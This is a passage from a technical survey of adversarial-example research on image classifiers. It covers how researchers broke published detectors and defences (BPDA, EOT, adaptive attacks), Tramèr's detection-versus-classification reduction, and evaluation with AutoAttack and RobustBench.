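The detector was not the obstacle. U comes from probabilities and not from logits, so its gradient varies too much for any single c to work. They abandoned G and sampled K fixed dropout patterns, each of which gives an ordinary network with its own logits. The new loss was the average of the usual logit loss over all K networks. If the target class wins in every one of them, it will probably win under fresh patterns too, and U will be low. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. (Averaging a loss over a defence's random choices is a case of expectation over transformation.)

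If they had stopped after the first attempt, the detector would have seemed to withstand a fully informed attacker most of the time. The same thing probably happened to Hendrycks and Gimpel when their informed attack failed. A badly chosen loss can make a defence look strong even when the attacker knows every parameter and uses a powerful optimiser.

Dropout made attacks harder. The mean distortion rose to 3.68 on MNIST and fivefold to 1.1 on CIFAR-10, though the changes to the CIFAR-10 images remained invisible. Carlini and Wagner call 3.68 the largest distortion any defence required, although they report 3.81 for kernel density. They consider dropout the only one of the ten defences not completely broken. Their explanation is that an example that survives random changes to a network must be nearly as robust as one that transfers to a different network.

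The simplest of the ten defences, also from Li and Li, blurs the image by replacing each pixel with the average of the 3 × 3 block around it. Blurring undid 80% of the unaware attacker's low-confidence examples, and examples that survived it needed about three times the distortion. But a convolutional layer can compute the same average, so the informed attacker treats the blur as an extra first layer and attacks the combined network. The mean distortion then does not increase.

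Keeping a detector's parameters secret added little protection. Against the extra-class method, adversarial examples made on a substitute network fooled the target 98% of the time. Their mean distance from the original inputs was 5.3, compared with 5.1 when neither network had a defence. Examples transferred between two copies of the hidden-layer network 84% of the time, and making the perturbations 28% longer raised this to 98%. Against the dropout method, they transferred 90% of the time, or 98% with perturbations 15% longer. Against the kernel density method, an attacker with only 5% of the training data did as well as one with full knowledge.

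### Five recommendations

Carlini and Wagner ended with advice for anyone proposing a defence, and remarked that most of the papers they had examined followed none of it:

1. Test with a strong iterative attack, and never with fast gradient sign or JSMA alone.
2. Show that an attacker who knows about the defence fails. This means building a differentiable function that is lowest when an image fools the classifier and passes the detector, and running a strong attack on it.
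3. Report true and false positive rates, including at least the true positive rate at 1% false positives. An accuracy of 60% could be very useful if there are no false alarms, and worthless if there are many.
4. Test on more than MNIST.
5. Release the source code. For seven of the ten defences they could not obtain any, even after writing to the researchers, and had to rebuild the defence themselves.

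They published their own code on a page called *Breaking Neural Network Detection Schemes*. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) extends the third point by asking defenders to show how accuracy on clean data falls as the threshold for rejecting inputs changes. It also notes that in some settings a system may reject adversarial examples but must still classify merely noisy images correctly.

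### Combined losses that waste the perturbation

The second recommendation is hard to carry out well. A common approach is to minimise the classifier's loss plus λ times the detector's score. However, the attack may push the detector's score far below its threshold while the image still has its correct label, so it uses part of the permitted perturbation on a goal it has already met. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) call this perturbation waste in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*. As with c, the attacker has to search for the right λ, and there may be no single value that works throughout the attack. G partly avoids the problem because its loss counts only the target's strongest rival at each step, whether that is another class or the "adversarial" output.

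Their first remedy is to work on one goal at a time. Each step follows the classifier's gradient if the image lacks the target label, and the detector's gradient if it has it. If the two gradients point in opposite directions, each step undoes the last. The second remedy therefore removes the part of each step that would affect the other goal. For example, suppose the classifier's loss falls fastest in the direction (2, 1) and the detector's score depends only on the first pixel. The attack then moves in the direction (0, 1), which still lowers the classifier's loss and leaves the detector's score unchanged.

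Bryniarski and colleagues used these attacks on four detectors that nobody had yet broken. The table shows the share of targeted attacks that succeeded without changing any pixel by more than 0.01. The figures for the new attack are at a false positive rate of 5%.

| Detector | What it looks for | Original evaluation | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | Traces of weaknesses planted during training | 2% | 100% |
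| Dense Layer Analysis | Unusual activity in hidden layers | at most 13% | 83% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | Disagreement with a second classifier that receives a transformed image | at most 9% | 93% |
| Steganalysis | Unusual differences between neighbouring pixels | 3% | 99% |

With a limit of 0.031, all four rates reached 100%. The steganalysis result is for a simplified version of the detector, which used a small neural network instead of the original ensemble of classifiers.

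Several detectors published in 2026 were tested against attackers who know about the detector. *GraphRectify* (2026), which transfers a detector built for one network to another, includes attacks on the classifier and detector together. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains its detector on PGD examples and tests it on four other attack families, including Carlini–Wagner, and on a detector-aware attack. *USAD* (2026) uses PGD to maximise the classifier's loss minus the detection statistic, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The two terms have equal weight, so if one is much larger than the other, the attack could waste its perturbation in the way Bryniarski and colleagues describe, and the detector would look better than it is. *Learning to Verify* (2026) recommends reporting the attack's success rate so that readers do not mistake a weak attack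 for a good detector.

### Is detection really easier?

Strong results for a new detector were hard to judge because there was no established baseline. Tramèr (2021) provided one in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* by proving that a robust detector can be turned into a robust classifier.

In the proof, a detector is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust at distance ε around an image x if it labels x correctly and, for every altered image within ε of x, either rejects it or gives the correct label. From such a detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2:

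1. Run the detector on the input. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the input, search within distance ε/2 for any image that it accepts, and use that image's label. If there is none, guess.

Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 and the detector rejects the result. The search must find an image, because x is within ε/2 of the altered input and the detector accepts x. Any image it finds is within ε/2 of the altered input, and therefore within ε of x. The detector is robust at that distance and accepts the image, so the label it gives is correct. By the same principle, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

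Conversely, one can turn a classifier robust at ε/2 into a detector robust at ε by rejecting any input within ε/2 of an image that the classifier labels differently. This detector's accuracy on clean images is only as high as the classifier's accuracy under attack.

The theorem makes it possible to compare a detector's results with those of the best robust classifiers. Tramèr did this for 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any known. Three of the 14 papers also appear in the ten-detector study:

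| Detector | Data and perturbation limit | Implied accuracy at half the limit | Best known classifier at half the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST, L∞ 0.5 | at least 98% | 94% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet, L∞ 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |

The last comparison is loose, since Hendrycks and Gimpel used the smaller Tiny-ImageNet. Most of the 14 papers had tested only fixed attacks, but the check also exposes weak adaptive tests. Raghuram and colleagues had attacked their own detector adaptively on CIFAR-10, within an L2 distance of 4. They reported a 5% classification error, 19% missed attacks and 20% false alarms, which together would leave at least 56% of images safe. The best known classifier kept 10% safe at the smaller distance of 2. On MNIST, Raghuram and colleagues had allowed a distance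 of 8.9, more than the average gap between a digit and the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could have substituted a genuine digit of a different class.

The reduction does not prove that any of these detectors fails. The search in the second step is intractable for a neural network, so the resulting classifier could be robust but far too slow to use. Tramèr doubts that extra computation alone can make a classifier so much more robust, because robust classifiers seem to be limited by a shortage of training data, but this argument rests on experience, not proof. The reduction's proof also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so it does not apply to the usual measure of an adversarial patch, the number of adjoining pixels it covers.

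Detection keeps a factor-of-two advantage in distance, and results from defences with mathematical guarantees match it closely. On CIFAR-10, one certified classifier guarantees 39% accuracy for pixel changes up to 4/255, and one certified detector guarantees 37% for changes up to 8/255. The theorem covers the worst possible attack, so it leaves open whether a detector could reliably catch attackers who do not know about it.

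## Misleading gradients and attacks fitted to the defence

Attackers evaded the adversarial-example detectors of 2017 by finding a loss that gradient descent could lower. Many later defences seemed to prevent this by rounding the image, changing it at random or putting it through a long calculation before classifying it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed that most of these defences relied on gradient masking, as defensive distillation had. They call the masking "obfuscated gradients" when it results from a defence's design rather than from what the network learns in training. They describe three kinds (shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding) and give a way to overcome each.

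### Shattered gradients and BPDA

A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, usually because the defence contains a step such as rounding. Suppose an image has a single pixel x, which the defence rounds to q(x), the nearest multiple of 0.25, before classifying the image. Suppose also that the correct class's margin is 3q(x) − 1.8. At x = 0.7, the rounded value is 0.75 and the margin is 2.25 − 1.8 = 0.45, so the label is correct. Nearby values of x also round to 0.75, so the true gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow, even though the label changes as soon as x falls below 0.625.

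Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) gives the attacker the missing direction. A network computes its logits in a forward pass and its gradient in a backward pass, which runs from the logits back to the pixels. BPDA keeps the rounding in the forward pass but replaces it in the backward pass with a similar function that has a useful slope. Rounding changes x only a little, so the attacker can treat it as the identity, q(x) ≈ x, which gives the margin a slope of 3. The attacker therefore darkens the pixel to x = 0.6, which lowers the rounded value to 0.5 and the margin to 1.5 − 1.8 = −0.3, changing the label.

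A shorter step, to 0.65, would have left the margin at 0.45. BPDA would still have given a slope of 3 there, so the next step would have gone in the same direction. Because its gradient is only approximate, BPDA often needs more iterations than an ordinary attack.

The forward pass has to stay exact. Suppose the margin were 3q(x) − 2 and the attacker dropped the rounding from both passes. At x = 0.65 the simplified margin would be −0.05, so the attack would appear to succeed, but the real margin would still be 0.25. When Athalye and colleagues tried this shortcut on two published defences, it was many times less effective than BPDA on one and did not work at all on the other.

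One of those two was thermometer encoding, which turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its developers designed an attack for this format, which left the network with 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ limit of 0.031, about eight brightness levels. BPDA reduced that to 0%. The developers also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80%, which BPDA cut to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47%, so adding the encoding made the network less robust. The network had trained against the developers' weaker attack and learned to resist only that attack.

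### Stochastic gradients and EOT

Some defences alter the image or the network at random each time they classify. The attacker may know how the defence makes its random choices, but not which ones it will make next, and the gradient for one choice can be wrong for most of the others. Suppose that there are two equally likely choices, and that brightening a pixel raises the loss by 3 per unit under one and lowers it by 1 under the other. Brightening helps the attacker on average. But an attack that uses the gradient from one choice at a time and changes the pixel by a fixed amount will brighten it half the time and darken it half the time, so it will make no progress on average.

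Expectation over transformation (EOT), the idea behind Carlini and Wagner's attack on the dropout detector, averages the gradient over several random choices before each step:

∇ E[loss(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇ loss(tᵢ(x))

Here E is the average over all random transformations t the defence might apply, and t₁ to tₙ are a fresh sample of them. With ten samples, the average in the example has the right sign about 95% of the time.

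One defence randomly resized each ImageNet photograph and placed it at a random position inside a slightly larger black frame, which allows about 12,500 combinations. Its developers attacked a small, fixed set of these, which left accuracy at 32.8%, and dismissed an attack on many more as "computationally impossible". EOT, which doesn't need to cover every combination, reduced accuracy to 0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten trials.

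### Vanishing or exploding gradients and reparameterisation

A defence may also run the image through a long loop before classifying it. The backward pass then multiplies the gradient by some factor in each round. Over 100 rounds, a factor of 0.9 shrinks the gradient to about 0.00003 of its original size, and a factor of 1.1 multiplies it by nearly 14,000.

Reparameterisation avoids the loop by searching only among images that the loop would leave unchanged. If the loop moved every point in a plane onto a circle of radius 1, an attacker could write each candidate as (cos z, sin z) and adjust z. The loop would not move these points, so the attacker would not need its gradient. The Carlini–Wagner attack uses a similar method in its tanh change of variables.

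Defense-GAN has a loop of this kind. It uses a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers z into a realistic image of a digit, and searches for the generated image closest to the input. It then classifies that image instead of the input. Athalye and colleagues searched over z and found generated images that looked like the original but received the wrong label. If Defense-GAN's search were perfect, it would return these images unchanged and misclassify every one. The actual search is imperfect and often returns a different image, which spoiled the attack and accounts for some of Defense-GAN's apparent robustness. Athalye and colleagues then switched to BPDA and succeeded 45% of the time.

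### Nine defences from one conference

To find out how common obfuscated gradients were, Athalye and colleagues examined the defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. They selected all nine that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof, excluding two papers with proofs and one that claimed only black-box robustness. They attacked each defence within the perturbation limits its developers had set.

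| Defence | Gradient problem | Data | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations, such as JPEG compression | shattered, some also stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
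| PixelDefend | vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training | none found | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | none found | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues report circumventing six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partially. Later summaries such as *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) omit this distinction.

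Local intrinsic dimensionality fits the pattern least well. This adversarial-example detector compares an input's distances to its neighbours, and its developers had not meant it as a defence. It missed high-confidence adversarial examples made with no knowledge of it, so attackers could evade it without repairing its gradients.

The last two defences in the table kept the robustness their developers had reported. For cascade adversarial training that was only 16%, but the developers had measured it with the Carlini–Wagner attack.

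### Warning signs and the 2019 checklist

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest gradient masking:

- **A single-step attack beats an iterated one.** An iterated attack can take the same step and then improve on it. If it does worse, it has probably become stuck in a local minimum.
- **A black-box attack beats a white-box one.** A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. In the developers' own tests of thermometer encoding with adversarial training, examples transferred from another model cut accuracy to 67%, while their white-box attack left 80%.
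- **Unlimited perturbation does not reach 100% success.** Without a limit, an attacker can replace the image with one from another class.
- **Random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed.** A useful gradient should find them far more easily than chance.
- **A larger limit does not bring more success.** Every image within the smaller limit is also within the larger one.

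The third sign can appear well before the perturbation is unlimited. At an L∞ distance of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image plain grey. The classifier must then give every image the same label, so with ten equally common classes its accuracy cannot exceed 10%. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, points to a defence at a leading security conference with a reported accuracy of over 60% on MNIST at that distance. Its developers also reported higher accuracy under attack (94%) than without an attack (83%). Their code applied BPDA where it did not belong, and removing it with a one-line change reduced accuracy to 0%. They revised the defence twice, and Carlini broke each version by changing one line, the first time by adding BPDA at a step that did need it.

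Attackers can use the same sign to detect faults in their own attacks. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) tests networks that read marks on ballots. One iterative attack using cross-entropy loss left accuracy at 16% even when it could set every pixel to any value. The researchers recognised this as gradient masking and then refined a different attack.

In 2019, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues set out a fuller standard in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. It asks defenders to state what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and then to attack the whole defence from end to end. Several of its checks test the attack itself:

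- Double the number of iterations. If the attack succeeds more often, the first run was too short.
- Fix a randomised defence's random choices. If the attack still fails, it is probably faulty.
- Include an attack that uses no gradients, one that sees only the predicted label, and a transfer from a similar model.
- Try any new attack on a model already known to be vulnerable.
- Count an image as safe only if it survives every attack.

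The last check can greatly lower the reported accuracy. Suppose that, out of ten images, one attack fools the classifier on images 1 to 6 and another fools it on images 5 to 10. Each attack alone leaves 40% accuracy, but at least one of them succeeds on every image, so the accuracy to report is 0%.

The guide warns against following its checklist mechanically, since a useless defence could pass every item. For example, gradient-free attacks also do badly against randomised defences, so comparing black-box and white-box attacks may reveal nothing. The guide also dismisses tests against an attacker unaware of the defence. Carlini and Wagner had used such an attacker only to show that some detectors failed even then. They regretted not making this clear and discouraged others from citing their study to support such tests.

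### Thirteen defences with better tests

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimate that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They picked thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences to represent different ideas, and circumvented every one without new techniques. They found no analysis of adaptive attacks in three of the papers, so "nearly all" is a little generous for this sample. A common mistake in the papers was to reuse an adaptive attack designed for an earlier defence without considering whether it suited the new one.

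One example is ME-Net, which deletes pixels at random, reconstructs the image from those that remain and classifies the result. Its developers tested it thoroughly, using BPDA to treat the whole process as the identity. When Tramèr and colleagues reproduced this attack on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ limit of 8/255, the network kept 35% accuracy. BPDA handled the missing gradient but not the randomness, because each step followed the gradient for only one random set of deleted pixels. The developers had restarted the attack several times, but every restart had the same problem. Averaging the gradient over 40 random sets at each step, which combines BPDA with EOT, reduced accuracy to 15%. A version with adversarial training fell from 50% to 32%, below the 40% or more that adversarial training achieves alone.

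Tramèr and colleagues then looked into the remaining 15%. The reconstructed image resembled the damaged image more than the original, so the identity was a poor approximation, but a more accurate use of BPDA worked slightly less well. They also attacked the classifier without the deletion and reconstruction, and could not get its accuracy below 10%. Training on damaged images had apparently made the network slightly more robust.

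The second case, *The Odds are Odd*, is an adversarial-example detector. It measures how far the predicted class's logit leads another class's, adds random noise to the image many times, and flags the image if the average lead drops too much. The idea is that noise disturbs adversarial examples more than ordinary images. These invented figures illustrate how two standard attacks get caught:

| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Drop |
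|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Carlini–Wagner example, κ = 0 | 0.1 | −3 | 3.1 |
| PGD example | 30 | 20 | 10 |

The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest perturbation, so its result lies just across the decision boundary and noise easily pushes it back. PGD raises the loss as far as it can, which gives the wrong class an abnormally large lead that noise can greatly reduce. The developers also combined PGD with EOT, which made the examples more resistant to noise but left the lead abnormally large, and the detector still caught most of them.

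An adversarial example that behaves like an ordinary image passes the detector. Tramèr and colleagues took an ordinary image xₜ from the target class and minimised ‖Z(x′) − Z(xₜ)‖² to give the altered image x′ the same logits as xₜ. This always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the results, or 10% in a version with ten kinds of noise. Adding EOT to the new objective lowered the detection rate to 0%, below the false-alarm rate on ordinary images. The developers' own attempt with EOT had failed because they applied it to the wrong objective.

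Even careful developers could design an attack that was too weak. One team trained a separate detector for each class and designed a sensible adaptive attack, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected the defence to hold. But the team's attack tried to raise the score of every wrong class's detector, when it only had to fool the detector for the class the classifier had predicted. Targeting one class at a time reduced accuracy from 30% to 11%. The accuracy of a second version of the defence fell only from 55% to 37%, so at least one of the thirteen defences kept some value.

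### The Carlini–Wagner attack as a weak test

*The Odds are Odd* shows how running the Carlini–Wagner attack unmodified had become a weak test. The attack's examples lie recognisably close to the decision boundary, and a defence can detect that closeness without being robust. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends the attack only as a starting point for L2 distance, to be adapted to each defence. Carlini, one of the attack's inventors, co-wrote both this guide and the 2020 study.

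The attack can still be strong when it targets the right function. Another of the thirteen defences compresses MNIST digits with a Fourier-type transform, to protect against changes to a few pixels. Its developers made adversarial examples for the classifier alone, some of them with the Carlini–Wagner L0 attack, and found that compression removed their effect. Tramèr and colleagues included the compression step in the function they attacked and ran the same L0 attack. It needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, against about 15 for an undefended network, so the defence had not made the network harder to attack.

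Tramèr and colleagues point out that for any attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. They conclude that people must design adaptive attacks by hand. This may be changing. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that AI agents using models as old as Claude Opus 4 broke 37% of real-world defences on their own.

### Recent cases

Diffusion purification adds noise to an image and then removes it with an image-generating model, in the hope of removing the perturbation too. *TARO* (2026) reports that two standard versions had 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under DiffBreak, an adaptive attack that makes smooth changes, which a denoising model tends to leave in place. The test used EOT with 20 samples and covered only 64 images. DiffBreak is not bound by the usual L2 or L∞ limits, so the result does not directly refute robustness claims made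 within those limits.

*Keep It Real* (2025) examines defences that compress and decompress an image before classifying it. Under adaptive attacks, accuracy collapsed for Hyperprior, which had been masking its gradients, but fell only a little for two others built to produce realistic-looking images. Against these two, PGD with the true gradients was usually the best attack or close to it, as one would expect without much gradient masking.

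Masked gradients can look convincing, as they did in a defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere. The defence makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, takes predictions from several layers of the network and combines them with an unusual voting rule, CrossMax. When its developers altered a blank image to make the network classify it as "cat", cat-like features appeared. This often happens with robust networks, so the gradients seemed trustworthy.

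Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, first checked the attack that the defence's developers had used to test it. They altered the network so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, but the attack found one only 60% of the time. It was therefore too weak to support any claim of robustness.

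They then built a stronger attack in stages. Because CrossMax masked the gradients, they replaced it with a simple average, attacked that version and transferred the results to the real defence. The table gives accuracy on 100 test images at an L∞ limit of 8/255. AutoAttack is a standard suite of attacks.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
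| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD transferred from the version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same with more samples and steps, and a loss on logits | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The first version of Zhang and colleagues' report overstated how well the attack worked. The attack ran in several stages, and a bug measured each stage's perturbation from the end of the previous stage instead of from the original image, so the total perturbation could far exceed the limit. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's developers, found the error. For the corrected PGD attack, Zhang and colleagues saved the adversarial examples to disk and used a separate program to check them against the original images and the unmodified defence.

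## Standard attack suites and automated evaluation

Designing an attack for each defence takes time and skill. A standard suite instead runs the same attacks with the same settings on every model, so anyone can use it and compare the results. The usual suite for image classifiers is AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. They presented it as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

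### Distance, or accuracy at a fixed limit

The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, so it produces a distance for every image. AutoAttack, like PGD, tests each image at a fixed limit ε. Most of its components solve this problem, where y is the correct label:

maximise loss(x + δ, y)
subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The result for a whole test set is the robust accuracy, the share of images that the network still classifies correctly under attack.

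Suppose two networks each classify five images correctly, and the nearest adversarial examples lie at the following L∞ distances, in brightness levels out of 255:

| Network | Distances | Accuracy at a limit of 4 | At 8 | At 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 9, 10, 11 | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| B | 6, 7, 9, 20, 30 | 100% | 60% | 40% |

A test at the common limit of 8 does not distinguish between the networks, although B is clearly more robust. The distances are more informative because they give the accuracy at every limit.

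A fixed limit makes the search easier, though. If the nearest adversarial example is at a distance of 7.5 and a distance-minimising attack stops at one 8.5 away, the image wrongly counts as safe at a limit of 8. An attack with a fixed limit only has to find some adversarial example within that limit, and it has no constant c to search for.

### Automatic step sizes

A bad choice of step size in PGD can make a network look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size the loss usually stopped rising after a few iterations, so running many iterations did not guarantee a strong attack.

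Their replacement, APGD (Auto-PGD), adjusts the step size as it goes. It starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to take a pixel from one end of its permitted range to the other. In a run of 100 iterations, it reviews its progress after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each review it halves the step size if either of these is true:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last review raised the loss.
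- The step size stayed the same at the last review, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since.

After halving the step size, APGD continues from the best image it has found. The long first period lets it explore the permitted region, and the later, smaller steps refine the result. Each update also has some momentum, combining three quarters of the new step with one quarter of the previous movement.

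Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks. With cross-entropy, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. It lost mainly on networks with masked gradients, where the largest fixed step size worked best. The average gain was small, with accuracy falling to 54.0% under APGD and 54.8% under the best single version of PGD. Replacing cross-entropy with a new loss lowered accuracy under APGD to 48.5%, so the loss mattered more than the step size, as Carlini and Wagner had found for their own attack.

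### The ratio loss, and why it needs a third class

The new loss is the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR(x, y) = −(Z(x)_y − max{Z(x)ᵢ : i ≠ y}) / (Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎)

Z₍₁₎ and Z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. The numerator, with its minus sign, is the Carlini–Wagner margin, which is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one. The denominator is the gap between Z₍₁₎ and Z₍₃₎, so the formula measures the margin as a fraction of that gap.

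If a classifier gives an image of a cat logits of 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.1 for fox, the margin is 1.0 − 2.0, or −1.0, and the ratio is −1.0/(2.0 − 0.1), or −0.53. Multiplying every logit by 100, as defensive distillation roughly does, changes the margin to −100 but leaves the ratio at −0.53. Adding 5 to every logit also leaves the ratio unchanged. If an attack changes the original logits to 1.4, 1.5 and 0.1, the ratio becomes 0.1/1.4, or 0.07, and the positive sign means that the classifier has mislabeled the image.

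The gradient of the plain margin loss doesn't vanish as that of cross-entropy can, but Croce and Hein point out that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask it too. In their tests, the margin loss and the ratio loss usually performed alike. On the network where the margin loss did worst by comparison, attacks using it left accuracy 21 percentage points higher than attacks using the ratio loss. The margin loss never outperformed the ratio loss by more than 5 points.

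The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss is undefined for a classifier that only decides between real and fake, because there is no third logit. Using the second-highest logit in the denominator instead would make the loss −1 for every correctly classified input. For example, logits of 3 and 1 would give −2/2, and logits of 1.01 and 1 would give −0.01/0.01. The loss would jump to 1 when the label changed, and its gradient would be zero everywhere else. Any loss on two logits that is unaffected by shifting and rescaling them has the same problem, because it can depend only on which logit is larger, which is the predicted label.

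AutoAttack's standard version needs even more classes. It uses a targeted form of the ratio, with target class t:

−(Z(x)_y − Z(x)ₜ) / (Z₍₁₎ − (Z₍₃₎ + Z₍₄₎)/2)

With the original denominator, the loss would stay at −1 whenever the target was the third-highest class. Averaging the third and fourth logits prevents this but requires at least four classes. The attack also tries nine targets, which is the number of wrong classes in MNIST and CIFAR-10.

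Anyone testing a forensic classifier therefore has to replace this component, for example with the plain margin. Leaving it out would remove the most reliable of AutoAttack's four attacks and keep the cross-entropy attack, whose gradients can round to zero.

### FAB, Square Attack and the combined result

AutoAttack runs four attacks in order: APGD with cross-entropy, APGD with the targeted ratio, FAB (fast adaptive boundary) and Square Attack. Each attack runs only on the images that the classifier still labels correctly after the earlier attacks.

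FAB is the closest of the four to the Carlini–Wagner attack, because it searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Like DeepFool, it approximates the decision boundary by a flat plane. AutoAttack's version uses the boundary with one target class at a time, since calculating the boundaries with every class at each step would take too much computation for a dataset with 1,000 classes. The attack succeeds if the perturbation it finds is within ε.

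Square Attack uses only the network's output scores. It changes randomly placed square patches of the image and keeps a change if it improves the loss, for up to 5,000 queries. Because it doesn't use gradients, gradient masking doesn't affect it.

These CIFAR-10 results, at a perturbation limit of about 8/255, illustrate why the suite needs different kinds of attack. The figures are robust accuracies, so a lower figure means a more successful attack.

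| Defence | Reported by its developers | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, ratio | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Adversarial interpolation training | 68.7% | 71.4% | 37.5% | 39.0% | 66.9% | 36.5% |
| A network by Pang and colleagues | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 15.5% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% |
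| k-Winners-Take-All | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

Testing with the cross-entropy attack alone would have made the network by Pang and colleagues look almost invulnerable, and FAB did not fool k-Winners-Take-All on any images. Across all the deterministic defences in the study, the ratio attack was never more than 12 points behind the best single attack. Each of the other three attacks was 59 to 89 points behind the best on the defence where it did worst.

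### How far published claims fell

Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 49 deterministic models, mostly from papers at leading conferences. For all but one, they found lower accuracy than the developers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The accuracy of one MNIST defence fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. For the remaining model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the developers' result, which they had obtained using a version of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations each.

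Randomised defences required changes to the suite. APGD used a form of EOT, averaging 20 gradients at each step, and Square Attack averaged its loss over 20 passes. FAB was unsuitable because its examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a small random change in the classifier can stop them from fooling it. In all nine tests, accuracy was lower than reported, by more than 10 points in seven.

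### RobustBench

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. The leaderboard limits perturbations to an L∞ distance of 8/255 or an L2 distance of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and to an L∞ distance of 4/255 on ImageNet. Developers must publish a paper about their method and share the trained model so that the maintainers can run the test themselves.

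Three rules restrict which models can enter the leaderboard, and they roughly match the three kinds of obfuscated gradients. A model's gradients must generally be non-zero, which excludes defences that round the input. It must produce the same output for the same image, which excludes random transformations. It must not run an optimisation loop while classifying, which excludes defences such as Defense-GAN. Croce and colleagues argue that most such defences only hinder gradient-based attacks, and that no standard test works reliably on all of them. They accept that the rules may bias the leaderboard. A defence's absence from it is not evidence that the defence failed.

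The maintainers also added a warning that flags a result as potentially unreliable if Square Attack lowers the accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the white-box attacks have finished. Such a drop means that a black-box attack has found examples the white-box attacks missed. The idea came from the k-Winners-Take-All defense, whose accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4% when Square Attack was run from 30 starting points instead of one.

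RobustBench lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved. In an April 2026 copy of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard for L∞ distance, the top model was a very large adversarially trained network from 2024, which classified 93.68% of images correctly when they were unaltered and 73.71% under attack. The original adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had 44.04% accuracy under attack, and the best entry from 2021 had 66.56%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the top model was a 2023 network with 75.22% accuracy on unaltered images and 42.66% under attack.

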